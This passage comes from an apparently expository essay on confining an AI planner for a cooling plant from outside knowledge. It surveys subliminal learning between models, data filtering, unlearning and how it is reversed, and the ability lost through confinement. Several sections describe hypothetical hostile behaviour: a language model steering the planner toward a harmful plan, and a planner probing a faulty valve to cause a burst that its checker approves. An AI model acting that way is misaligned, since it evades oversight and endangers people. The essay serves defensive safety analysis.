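The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in the student's probability of naming the teacher's animal. Even in the bottom row, where the median gain was low, the largest gain was 61 points. Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, and the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Other researchers have found less transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that none of three animal preferences passed from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student through numbers.

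All of these language-model students had already learned some language, unlike a planner trained only on pump schedules. Tang and colleagues also tested students taken from early in pretraining. Students taken after 2,000 of 143,000 pretraining steps picked up almost nothing when learning from probabilities, even from fully trained teachers. That is encouraging for a planner trained from scratch, but students taken at step 4,000 could acquire the preference.

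Picking up a fondness for owls would not lead a planner to burst a pipe, but picking up information about a particular valve might. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a model could pass on something close to that kind of information. They taught a language model, the teacher, to predict the outputs of a small random network, an arbitrary rule that nobody could work out by reasoning. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary questions, and a filter removed digits and anything related to the task. A student from the same starting model learned part of the rule from this material, but only when it also received the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next words or word pieces. Its predictions then explained 38 percent of the variation, compared with 92 percent for the teacher and 27 percent for a simple linear formula. With the text alone, the student explained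 none of the variation.

An existing skill passed more easily. Text alone raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27 to 60 percent, but a student from a different model family gained nothing from the same kind of text. In other experiments, number lists passed on a tendency to cheat at chess and a habit of answering in French only when the prompt contained a woman's name. So the channel can carry conditional behavior, and informed exploitation of the valve would be conditional too.

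It is uncertain how far this extends to a planner trained from scratch, partly because the transfer depends on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the transfer disappeared when training adjusted all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. Feng and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The fully trained student named the cat 3 percent of the time, and the one with the smallest add-on did so 87 percent of the time. They don't conclude that LoRA causes the effect, because full training also transfers the preference when it uses far more data. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer under full training. Training a planner from scratch adjusts all its parameters, which should weaken the effect,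 but it may also use an enormous amount of data, which could strengthen it.

The engineers can close this route by generating scenarios with an ordinary program that reads only the world model. If they use a language model instead, they should give the planner only the language model's text, not its probabilities. Even then, the full length of the text counts as a possible leak. Training penalties are an unreliable defence. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a penalty that suppresses transfer and preserves task performance, but the penalty targets a particular trait, and the engineers do not know which fact to target. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, several standard penalties on large parameter changes strengthened transfer.

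If AI systems write the world model, as in Dalrymple's 2022 design, it could also contain hidden signals. A planner might learn from variable names and the order of equations, which mean nothing to a reviewer. A simple program could rename the variables and put the equations in a standard order before training.

### Hints that steer the search

A language model can influence the planner's choices without teaching it anything. Suppose there is time to score only 50 of the 1,000 accepted plans, and a language model chooses which 50. If the language model has information about the valve and its goal is to do harm, it can list one harmful plan that scores well and 49 plans that score poorly, so the planner always picks the harmful one. Inspecting the planner would not reveal this, because the information about the valve stays in the language model.

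Outside knowledge can reach the planner through very little information. For example, naming one of 1,000 plans takes about 10 bits. Hints that set the starting state of the planner's network, as in the 2023 account of Dalrymple's plan, could carry far more, since that state may consist of millions of numbers.

Some people want the hints to have this influence. In an online discussion of the plan, one commenter suggested prompting a language model to propose the policies that a "benevolent steward of the civilisation" would choose. The commenter expected these proposals to influence which of the policies that meet the specification training would produce. A language model with good goals and information about the valve could steer the planner away from all ten bad plans. But engineers who could rely on those goals would have much less need for a confined planner.

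Ammann's uniqueness requirement would stop hints from changing the outcome if someone could prove that no other accepted plan scores higher. Good hints would then shorten the search and bad ones would lengthen it. Such a proof is feasible for 1,000 plans but not for most real problems. An easier measure is to let the language model choose only from a short menu. If the menu has eight search strategies, written in advance by people without access to the plant's records, the choice carries at most three bits and the limit is 8 percent.

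### What the planner observes in use

Once the planner is running, outside knowledge can reach it through the tasks people give it. For example, an instruction to cool the network tonight and keep valve 12 below 8 bar reveals that somebody distrusts valve 12. Engineers can limit this by replacing free text with a form whose fields come from the world model, and by giving the checker a copy of the completed form.

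Sensors are harder to deal with, because any planner that must act on real observations will learn something about the real world. Ten sensors that each send a 12-bit reading every second deliver more than 10 million bits a day, so the doubling rule offers no protection. If the engineers disconnected the sensors and had the planner write its whole schedule in advance, it would learn nothing about the real plant, but it could not respond when a pump failed.

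Robotics researchers rely on this kind of learning when they train a policy in many versions of a simulation. Friction, weights and motor strengths differ between versions, so no single way of moving works in all of them, and the policy does best if it infers which version it is in. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) describes two ways to make this possible. In one, a separate estimator takes recent states and actions and outputs physical quantities, such as friction, which the policy uses. In the other, the policy has an internal memory that summarizes past events, and training determines what the memory keeps. If the robot pushes a box and it moves less than usual, the memory changes, which changes the next push.

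*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) measures how much such a policy learns. The researchers trained the policy on simulated cubes of varying size without telling it the size. They divided the size range into eight equal parts, so a blind guess left 3 bits of uncertainty. They then trained a second network to predict the size from the policy's memory. In simulated tests, the memory gained about 0.9 bits of information about the size in less than five seconds, and the remaining uncertainty eventually settled at about 2 bits. The memory may have held more information than the second network could extract.

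It mainly stored information that was useful for the task. A simpler test, predicting only whether a quantity was above or below average, succeeded more than 80 percent of the time for the cube's size but only 50 to 60 percent for its weight, which mattered less for turning the faces. In a related task with a plain block, policies trained on a wider variety of simulations stored more about the block's size. Varied training is one of the better defences against uninformed exploitation because it helps a policy cope with model errors, but it also makes a planner quicker to learn about the real plant.

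A controller can adapt to conditions that were absent from its training. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on simulated robots, none of which had three legs. When they locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, it was walking again after two or three seconds. When they cut off the robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds and then began moving forward with large swings of the thigh.

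A planner at the cooling plant could learn about the sticking valve in a similar way. Suppose the valve becomes sluggish near the bad combination. A hostile planner could try each combination briefly, detect the slow response, and return when a burst would do the most damage. Because the valve never sticks in the world model, the checker would approve the whole policy, but training also gives the planner no practice at finding or exploiting the fault. The robot's controller adapted in order to walk, which its reward had always favored, so it is only weak evidence that a planner would go looking for faults.

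Engineers can restrict what the readings reveal by using an explicit estimator, which can report only the quantities its designers listed. If the list contains temperature, flow and pump wear, and the planner has no other memory or access to raw readings, a sticking valve can appear only as a slightly wrong figure for one of those quantities. The checker can receive the same figures. But a planner that cannot represent a sticking valve cannot work around one, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* warns that any such list rests on assumptions that may not hold in reality. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) notes that an earlier design with such an estimator had never run on a real robot, and compares ways of training an estimator for a robot arm that pushes a box.

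The monitor that compares readings with the world model should receive everything the planner receives, and more often. If a slow valve triggers the backup controller on the planner's first visit, the planner cannot return.

### Freezing the planner or letting it learn

Engineers can freeze a planner by fixing its parameters when training ends. It can still adapt through its memory, as the robot hand did, but they can erase that memory. When the researchers reset the hand's memory partway through a trial, it slowed down and had to identify the cube's properties again. At the plant, with a nightly reset, the planner would start each day with only what it had learned from the world model. A hostile planner might get around this by leaving a valve in a position that carried information to the next day, so the engineers would also have to return the plant to a standard state.

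Resets also remove useful lessons. Liu and colleagues made a robot walk on two legs that had no ankle motors. It fell on the first attempt and walked steadily on the third because the controller kept a record of its earlier falls.

The alternative is to let real experience change the parameters. *CARoL* (2025) trained two driving policies in simulation, one for concrete and one for slippery grass, then adapted them into a policy for real rocks, whose grip it estimated to be between the two. It collected data from 20 manually driven trials, then repeatedly ran the current policy and updated it on the results. After such training, the parameters contain facts about the ground that the simulator lacks. Erasing a memory does not remove these facts, and every update adds more. Each update also produces a new policy that a checker would have to approve.

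A confined planner can learn from experience if the lessons go through the world model. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes adapting a walking policy inside a learned model of the robot's movement. With the adapted policy, the real robot stayed upright and kept a regular gait while carrying 15 kilograms, whereas it sagged under the load with a policy trained on a narrow range of simulations. At the plant, the engineers would make each correction in the world model, which the checker shares, before retraining the planner. Corrections can introduce new errors. In the robot work, a learned model predicted stable walking for a policy that failed badly in the reference simulator. Reviewing each correction also takes time, and until the review is finished the plant has to run on the old model, while the monitor checks for readings that do not fit it.

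## Removing knowledge from a pretrained planner

Engineers who start from a pretrained system, as ARIA's 2024 thesis does, have to remove outside knowledge it already has, whereas those who train a planner from scratch have to keep that knowledge out. They can filter the pretraining data, make the trained system unlearn specific things, or copy only the skill they need into a smaller system. Much of the research on these methods aims to stop language models from helping people make weapons, so the experiments remove topics such as dangerous biology rather than technical facts such as how valves work.

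### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to test whether a model stays ignorant of material it never saw. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The material in question was biology, such as how researchers modify viruses, that could stand in for knowledge of biological weapons.

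A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the target topics. A simple program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strong version of the filter removed all flagged documents, 8.42 percent of those in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final phase, and removed only 4.96 percent of that phase's documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

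The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Measuring the missing biology was harder, because a model can score 46 percent on the standard four-option test by always choosing the longest answer. So the researchers also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance.

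They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the target biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of the target material. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles undid circuit breaking, but taught the filtered models nothing about the target. This is encouraging for a planner, which would continue training in the world model after pretraining.

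The filtered models could still use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood retraining combined with a supplied abstract.

That is a weakness for anyone worried about weapons, but it is partly an advantage for confinement, because a planner that read nothing about pumps in pretraining could still use whatever the world model contains about them. But it could just as easily use a stray sentence from the old maintenance report.

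Filtering whole documents is crude because a harmless web page may contain one revealing sentence. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to keep models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology.

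The effect of filtering was measured by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered model. For the largest model, filtering out documents reduced this to about a thirtieth of the compute actually used. Removing tokens reduced it to less than a seven-thousandth, and the effect grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

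These results depend on an accurate filter. The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, and Rathi and Radford found that adding even a few errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold helps, but also removes more useful text. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

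Suppose 100 documents in the pretraining data mention the sticking valve, and a filter has a 99 percent chance of catching each one. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of missing at least one. A single mention could be enough to reveal the bad combination to the planner, though the planner might also learn nothing from it.

A filtered model may also still register that a removed subject is unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford trained a simple predictor on the internal states of filtered models. It could tell medical words from other words almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model, but it struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. They suggest that the models learn to separate text they trained on from text they did not. The internal states of a filtered planner might therefore indicate that valve faults are unfamiliar, without containing any information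 about which valve is faulty.

### Unlearning

Unlearning adjusts a trained model's parameters so that it does badly on examples of what it should forget and well on examples of what it should retain. A leading method called RMU pushes the model's internal activity on the examples it should forget toward a random pattern.

A model can easily relearn the forgotten knowledge. Rathi and Radford retrained a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU, and a filtered model that had never seen the medical tokens, until each predicted medical text as well as an ordinary model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed 13 times less text than the filtered model. Its predictions were much worse at the start but improved almost immediately. Poor predictions right after unlearning are therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

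Forgotten knowledge can sometimes be restored without further training on it. *KUDA* (2026) describes earlier attacks that restored knowledge by training the model on the retained examples or by storing its parameters at lower precision. It concludes that existing methods "tend to obscure knowledge rather than remove it". The engineers at the cooling plant could restore knowledge by accident, because they would train the planner further on the pumps and valves in the world model and might then store its parameters at lower precision so that it ran on cheaper computers.

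*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that removed knowledge returns because existing methods mostly change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, which retraining easily restores. Changing the weaker patterns gives more lasting results. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resists relearning better than several older ones, but falls short of training a new model without the unwanted data. *BLADE* (2026) beat seven other methods on one test of forgetting, but its forgetting weakened after a single training pass through the forgotten examples.

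*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes changes to pretraining data as "an effective means of limiting dual-use knowledge" and the robustness of unlearning as "a persistent challenge".

A model may also be able to work out a forgotten fact from others it retains. Suppose the planner forgets that valve 12 sticks in the cold but retains the facts that valve 12 uses a certain motor and that this motor is weak in the cold. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) presents a method that maps such chains of reasoning and removes a minimal set of links that breaks them all. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested current unlearning methods and found that multi-step questions sometimes recovered the lost knowledge more easily than direct ones.

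*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) defines which training examples would ideally go. Let M measure how well a model can reproduce the target facts. The support that example j gives to those facts is

Δⱼ = M(trained on everything) − M(trained on everything except j)

The ideal list contains the examples the engineers already wanted to remove, plus every other example whose Δⱼ is at least some small threshold. Finding it exactly would require retraining the model once for each example, so the method estimates the list from a graph of related examples. Even the ideal list can miss duplicates. If two reports describe the same fault and neither is on the original list, removing one leaves M almost unchanged because the other remains, so both have a Δⱼ near zero and stay in the training data.

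### Copying only the skill

In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. Training the student only on pump schedules does little to teach it the teacher's other knowledge. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists distillation within a domain, alongside unlearning, as a way to exclude risky knowledge.

The same document describes a stricter version, in which engineers turn part of what an AI system has learned into formally verified code. It calls this "a form of capability reduction" if the system can express only some of its knowledge in such code. For example, a physicist could usually program a rocket-steering algorithm they had discovered, but not the algorithm they use to recognise their mother.

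A verified program for the cooling network might be a few hundred lines long. Engineers could read all of it, and it would be too short to contain a sample of the internet, but it could easily contain seven bits about the valve. Suppose an informed, hostile teacher includes a rule to run valve 12 at 9 bar for twenty minutes on nights below −5 degrees, which saves energy in the world model. The engineers can understand the rule, and the checker can prove that it is safe according to the model. But the code doesn't show that the teacher chose those numbers because the real valve sticks under those conditions.

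The engineers would do better to ask for a general program that can schedule any cooling network, and then enter the plant's details from the world model themselves. If the student is a neural network, it could imitate the teacher's solutions for thousands of invented plants. Knowledge of a fault in one particular real valve would then have few ways to reach the student, though in subliminal learning, unrelated data can carry some traits from one network to another. General knowledge is harder to keep out. If the teacher has learned that many real valves stick in the cold, it could favor cold, high-pressure schedules for every plant.

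Distillation can also make unlearning last longer. Lee and colleagues (2025) trained new networks to imitate models that had undergone unlearning, so the new networks copied the models' remaining behavior but not their parameters. According to Rathi and Radford, a network trained this way can match one trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the experiments covered models of up to 500 million parameters and 500 steps of hostile retraining. The tests of filtering were much larger.

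### Models that should not know the future

Testing whether knowledge is missing is difficult without a list of what should be missing. Language models trained only on text from before a certain year avoid this problem, because they should know nothing about later events. Telling an ordinary model to ignore later events doesn't work reliably. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites research by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which models told to respect a historical boundary still recalled economic data they should have ignored.

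In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931. They filtered the text for anachronisms, but an earlier, smaller version still clearly contained knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The larger one contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from misdated modern documents, or from later introductions and footnotes in old books. Modern systems for transcribing scanned pages can also insert modern facts.

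Training after the main phase also introduced modern habits. Levine and colleagues used a current AI system to judge the model's answers, and the smaller version began to answer in numbered lists like those in internet articles.

TypewriterLM, a model with a cut-off of 1913, had stricter safeguards. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe building the model's vocabulary from the old texts alone. To train it to follow instructions, they used only answers whose words came from a historical source, apart from a short list of common function words. They then asked it and four other date-limited models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The figures below give the share of events for which each model supplied some correct information that was not in the question, whether or not it gave the right year.

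| Model | Last year of text | Earlier events | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The low rates in the last column may understate what the models learned about later events, because the models also failed to recall much of what they were supposed to know. TypewriterLM described only a fifth of the earlier events, so it could well have read about many later ones without describing them. The models that knew the most about earlier events also leaked the most about later ones. A more capable planner might likewise reveal leaks that a weaker one trained on the same data had not.

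Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a library catalogue that dated some journals by the year they began. The filter relied on those dates, so it let through volumes printed decades later. An engineering archive could easily contain similar errors.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports a cleaner test of date-limited models, using the ChronoGPT-Instruct series, in which each model has a different cut-off. The models correctly answered 67 of 83 questions about American presidents from before their cut-offs and 76 of 80 about major events from before them. They correctly predicted none of the later presidents or events. Because they recalled the past well, their failure on later events is better evidence that they lack later knowledge than TypewriterLM's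 low scores are. But leaked knowledge of presidents and major events is the easiest to look for, and knowledge of a fault in one make of valve would be much harder to find.

### Inferring facts that nobody wrote down

Even if the filter removes every document that mentions the fault, the remaining documents may still imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on their distances from other places. All of those places were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no document identified a coded city. When asked which city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average. It could also often pick out a typical food of the city's country.

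The model did this without writing out any reasoning. It did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the distances in the prompt instead of training the model on them, so it probably made the inference during training, when it wrote no reasoning that anyone could read.

In another task, each training example was the result of a single coin flip. Each copy of the model trained on flips of one coin, which landed heads either 70 or 80 percent of the time, and the probabilities the copies gave showed which coin it was in 22 of 24 cases. Telling the two coins apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model had combined many weak pieces of evidence. A plant's records could contain similar evidence. For instance, hundreds of orders for replacement motors might show a slight rise after cold weeks, and a filter that looks for descriptions of faults would keep all of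 those orders.

This ability was unreliable. The models failed on some harder tasks, and the researchers had built special datasets in which nearly every example concerned the hidden fact. They doubted that the models of the time could make the much more complex inferences that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both, and both models are now old.

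*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines models' related ability to use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about later training data. A pretrained planner that then practises in the world model is in the same position. Engineering knowledge from pretraining could help it notice clues such as the stiff rubber seal, which a planner trained only in the model would have to find without that knowledge.

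### Removing everything the model lacks

In all of the filtering and unlearning experiments, the researchers specified in advance what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues had thousands of documents on the biology they wanted to remove, and the formula for Δⱼ requires a test of whether the model still knows particular facts. In the earlier notation, removing a topic T aims to bring I(θ;T|W) close to zero, but confinement requires I(θ;R|W) to be zero, where R is everything about the real world that could matter.

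Nobody can list all the relevant facts that the world model lacks. If the engineers could, it would usually be better to add them to the model, so that the checker could reject the ten bad plans. Filtering the planner's training data is more useful for facts the engineers know about but can't put in the model, such as the fifteen-variable rule the reviewers dropped because no engineer understood it. The engineers could remove the records behind that rule, although the planner might still infer it from other records.

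They could also reverse the filter and keep only documents whose contents are already in the world model. A strict version would leave the planner with little more than a written copy of the model, without the broad skills that are the reason for pretraining it. A looser version might remove everything about industrial plants. But it would keep a history of the space shuttle, which would probably explain how cold stiffened the rubber seals that failed on Challenger in 1986.

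Partial removal could still make informed exploitation much less likely, because a planner may be unable to use the fragments of a report that remain. But it doesn't provide a useful guarantee. If 99 percent of a 10,000-bit report is removed, 100 bits remain, and seven are enough to eliminate the limit on harm.

Filtering by source may work better than filtering by topic for some facts. Evidence that a worker dropped a valve in 2019 is probably in the plant's own records and a few messages to the manufacturer. Engineers could exclude everything from those sources, or anything that names the plant, without knowing that the valve is faulty. They could not do the same for the behavior of cold rubber, because people describe it in car manuals, chemistry textbooks and complaints about leaking windows.

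## What confinement costs in ability

Removing all text that might describe how cold affects rubber also removes much of what people have written about running pumps well. Without that text, a planner may find worse plans in the world model, and it may fail to understand loosely stated tasks. People may also have to write more into the world model, because a confined planner has no knowledge beyond it. Experiments that compare narrow and broad AI systems often measure these three problems together, although only the first concerns how well the planner plans.

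### Knowing where to search

Suppose one plan in a million would cut the cooling plant's energy use by a fifth, and the planner has no information about which one. If it draws plans at random and scores each one in the world model, it needs a million tries on average to find such a plan, and about three million for a 95 percent chance of success.

Outside knowledge reduces this number by telling the planner where to look. A handbook might advise slowing the pumps at night. If half of all plans follow that advice, and the good plans are all in that half, then one plan in 500,000 is good among those left to search. The advice was worth one bit, and each further bit of useful guidance halves the search again. If a share p of all plans is good and the planner has b bits of guidance, then

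average tries = 1 / (p × 2ᵇ)

until the average reaches one. The last column below assumes that a single computer takes an hour to score each plan.

| Bits of guidance | Average tries | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| 5 | 31,250 | 3.6 years |
| 10 | 977 | 41 days |
| 15 | 31 | 31 hours |
| 20 | 1 | 1 hour |

Guidance is less valuable when plans can be scored quickly or in parallel. At an hour per plan, a thousand computers would finish the unguided search in about six weeks. If scoring a plan took one second, one computer would finish in 12 days.

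The formula is the doubling rule for leaked bits, applied to good plans instead of harmful ones. A handbook may contain both useful guidance and information about the sticking valve, and engineers who don't know that the valve sticks cannot separate the two.

The world model's scores can, however, guide a confined planner's search. Suppose a plan has ten settings with ten options each, and only one of the ten billion combinations is good. If the score rises with every correct setting, the planner can adjust one setting at a time and needs at most 100 tries. If every combination but the right one scores zero, the planner learns almost nothing from a failed try. Energy use is a helpful score because a slightly better schedule uses slightly less energy. Scoring a proof is closer to all or nothing, although the planner can learn from easier problems which kinds of step tend to work.

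A confined planner cannot find a plan that uses something the world model leaves out, however long it searches. Suppose an additive that lowers the coolant's freezing point would let the plant save energy on winter nights, but the model doesn't include it. An informed planner could not get a plan that uses the additive approved either, because the checker cannot compute what the additive would do. But it could suggest that the engineers add the additive to the model, which a confined planner cannot do.

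### Games

The best-known evidence that a planner can do without outside knowledge comes from Go. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol. A year later AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters, with only the rules, and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then beat the 2016 version by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within a day. DeepMind later extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero.

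Go is a nearly ideal setting for a confined planner. Its rules are a world model without errors, simulating a game takes little compute, and nothing outside the rules affects who wins.

MuZero, which has to learn its model of each game from play, matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi in 2019 and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. davidad writes in the draft of his architecture that MuZero "can probably still beat GPT-4 at Go". He was guessing, and GPT-4 is now old, but the comparison is a fair reason not to assume that a system with broader knowledge is better at every task.

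### Geometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, offers a closer comparison. It solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules to a diagram until it can deduce nothing more. If the problem is still unsolved, a language model suggests a point to add to the diagram. The right point can let the engine complete the proof, so the language model guides the search. The engine solved 14 of 30 selected problems alone and 25 with the language model.

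AlphaGeometry's language model learned only from synthetic proofs, none of which started from a human problem. A program drew random diagrams, the engine deduced what it could from them, and the program then traced each fact back to the points and steps that proved it. The model is close to a confined planner because everything it learned follows from the rules that also check its suggestions.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) tests whether pretraining improves a model's performance. The researchers trained a language model with 3.3 billion parameters from scratch on their synthetic proofs of about 300 million theorems. They also trained a Gemini model of the same size, already pretrained on public mathematical datasets, on the same proofs. The pretrained model started with a lower error, but the two models' errors had converged after 200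 billion tokens. The models also performed equally well on a set of 50 olympiad problems.

This comparison is an unusually strict test of the confined model because it does not account for the extra training that the pretrained model benefited from. That model's pretraining was mathematical, though, so the result does not establish what pretraining on a broad sample of the internet would add.

The pretraining had some value, because the two models tended to suggest slightly different points and did better together than either did alone. The full AlphaGeometry 2 runs several models in parallel and shares the facts they prove among them. It solved 42 of the 50 problems, compared with 38 for a configuration that kept the first AlphaGeometry's setup, though pretraining may explain only part of that difference.

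Even with a well-trained language model to guide it, the system still had to search a lot. When the model offered only its most likely suggestion, the system solved 2 of the 26 problems that needed extra points. With 32 varied suggestions, it solved 9. The remaining gains came from searching through sequences of suggestions.

When the paper appeared, two general reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and an early Gemini model, solved none of the 50 problems. Within a year, *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) described InternGeometry, an agent built on a general language model with 32 billion parameters. The agent solved 44 of the 50, with up to 256 attempts at each. It trained on 13,000 geometry examples, whereas AlphaGeometry 2 used about 23,000 times as many.

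With outside knowledge, InternGeometry therefore needed far fewer examples but solved only two more problems. Needing fewer examples matters little in geometry, because a program can generate millions of synthetic theorems. It would matter a great deal for a planner whose world model took an hour to score each plan.

AlphaGeometry 2 could not attempt six of the 50 problems because its language cannot express inequalities or a variable number of points. Without those concepts the search cannot start, as with the additive that the plant's model leaves out. Two other problems involve techniques, such as inversion, that the engine lacks. Both can in principle be solved without them, but the search would take longer because the proofs would be longer and need more extra points.

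### General mathematics

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof for algebra and number theory, starting from a language model already trained on code and mathematical writing. Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into the formal language of the proof assistant Lean. AlphaProof was then trained by reinforcement learning to prove or disprove the formal versions, with Lean checking every step. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth.

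AlphaProof was only partly confined. Most of its practice took place inside Lean, but people had written the texts it started from and the problems it practised on. The choice of problems also guided it toward statements worth proving, out of the endless number that can be expressed in Lean.

In 2026, models with broad pretraining moved from contest problems to open research questions. Guidance should help a lot with these questions, because good answers are rare and wrong ones give few hints.

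The success of these models can't be used to measure what AlphaProof lost through its narrower training, because the systems are two years apart, differ in size and computing power, and worked on different problems. Still, broad reading plausibly helped the 2026 models a lot. A research problem may depend on definitions and methods from several branches of mathematics, and Lean's rules give little indication of which to use. A prover confined to those rules could in principle rediscover every method, since the proofs all follow from the same axioms, but the search might be impossibly long.

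Much of that knowledge could go into the world model instead. Lean has a large library of formalized theorems and definitions. A prover trained on the whole library would learn a lot of human mathematics, all of which would also be available to the checker. Confinement is also less necessary in mathematics than in a cooling plant, because a valid proof is valid no matter who found it, and the axioms make no claims about physical equipment, such as valves, that could turn out to be false.

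### Robots with and without web data

Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot shows how well a small system can perform a physical task without broad knowledge. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan et al., 2024) describes the robot's 17 separate skills, such as returning a serve or aiming a backhand. Each skill is a network of about 10,000 parameters, trained entirely in simulation. A basic forehand or backhand took roughly 2.4 billion simulated steps across 6,000 parallel simulations. The robot won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never played. It beat every beginner and 55 percent of the intermediate players, but lost to all of the most advanced ones.

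The training was not strictly confined, because the simulated balls started with positions and speeds recorded from real play. The researchers alternated between simulation and matches against people, adding new recordings each time. The system learned from these recordings which shots people hit, a small part of all physically possible shots. Engineers could give a checker the same recordings by adding them to the world model. D'Ambrosio and colleagues did not test a web-trained system on the same robot, so the match results cannot show whether broader knowledge would have helped.

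Research on robots that handle everyday objects has taken the opposite approach. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a November 2026 survey, most work on initializing robot policies starts with a model pretrained on images and text, or on video. As a result, few researchers train the same network from random initialization, so fair comparisons are scarce.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, trained each of three networks on robot demonstrations twice, once from its web-pretrained parameters and once from random ones, with the same training settings. The first of two simulated tests counts how many tasks a robot completes in a row, up to five, in a scene that looks different from those in training. The second measures success at simple pick-and-place tasks.

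| Network | Tasks in a row, pretrained | Tasks in a row, random start | Pick-and-place, pretrained | Pick-and-place, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 3.86 | 1.38 | 48.00% | 15.75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 4.06 | 1.77 | 46.75% | 18.20% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 1.13 | 55.25% | 14.50% |

The loss is severe, but a confined planner may lose less ability. The networks had billions of parameters and had to learn to interpret images from robot demonstrations alone, in 30,000 to 50,000 training steps. A planner that practises in a world model can train for far longer, as the table-tennis robot did, and wouldn't have to start with so large a network.

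Zhang and colleagues also studied what pretraining contributes, and their results point to vision more than general knowledge. When they froze the part of a network that processes images, so that robot training could not adjust it, the robot completed at least one fewer task in a row. The correlation between a pretrained model's general ability and its success was 0.84 on one benchmark but slightly negative on the other two. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* describes another experiment, which changed only the pretrained model and kept the robot data and training budget fixed. A model that specialized in locating objects in images did best in every unfamiliar setting. A planner for a cooling plant reads temperatures and flow rates instead of photographs, so it would gain less from this kind of pretraining.

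For robots, the useful part of pretraining may be hard to separate from the rest. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, found that what a model had learned from images and text was a key source of its later skill at moving a robot. Adjusting all of the model's parameters for robot work gave a less reliable starting point than training a small add-on, apparently because it disturbed what the model had already learned. Stripping out outside knowledge after pretraining would deliberately disturb that same learning.

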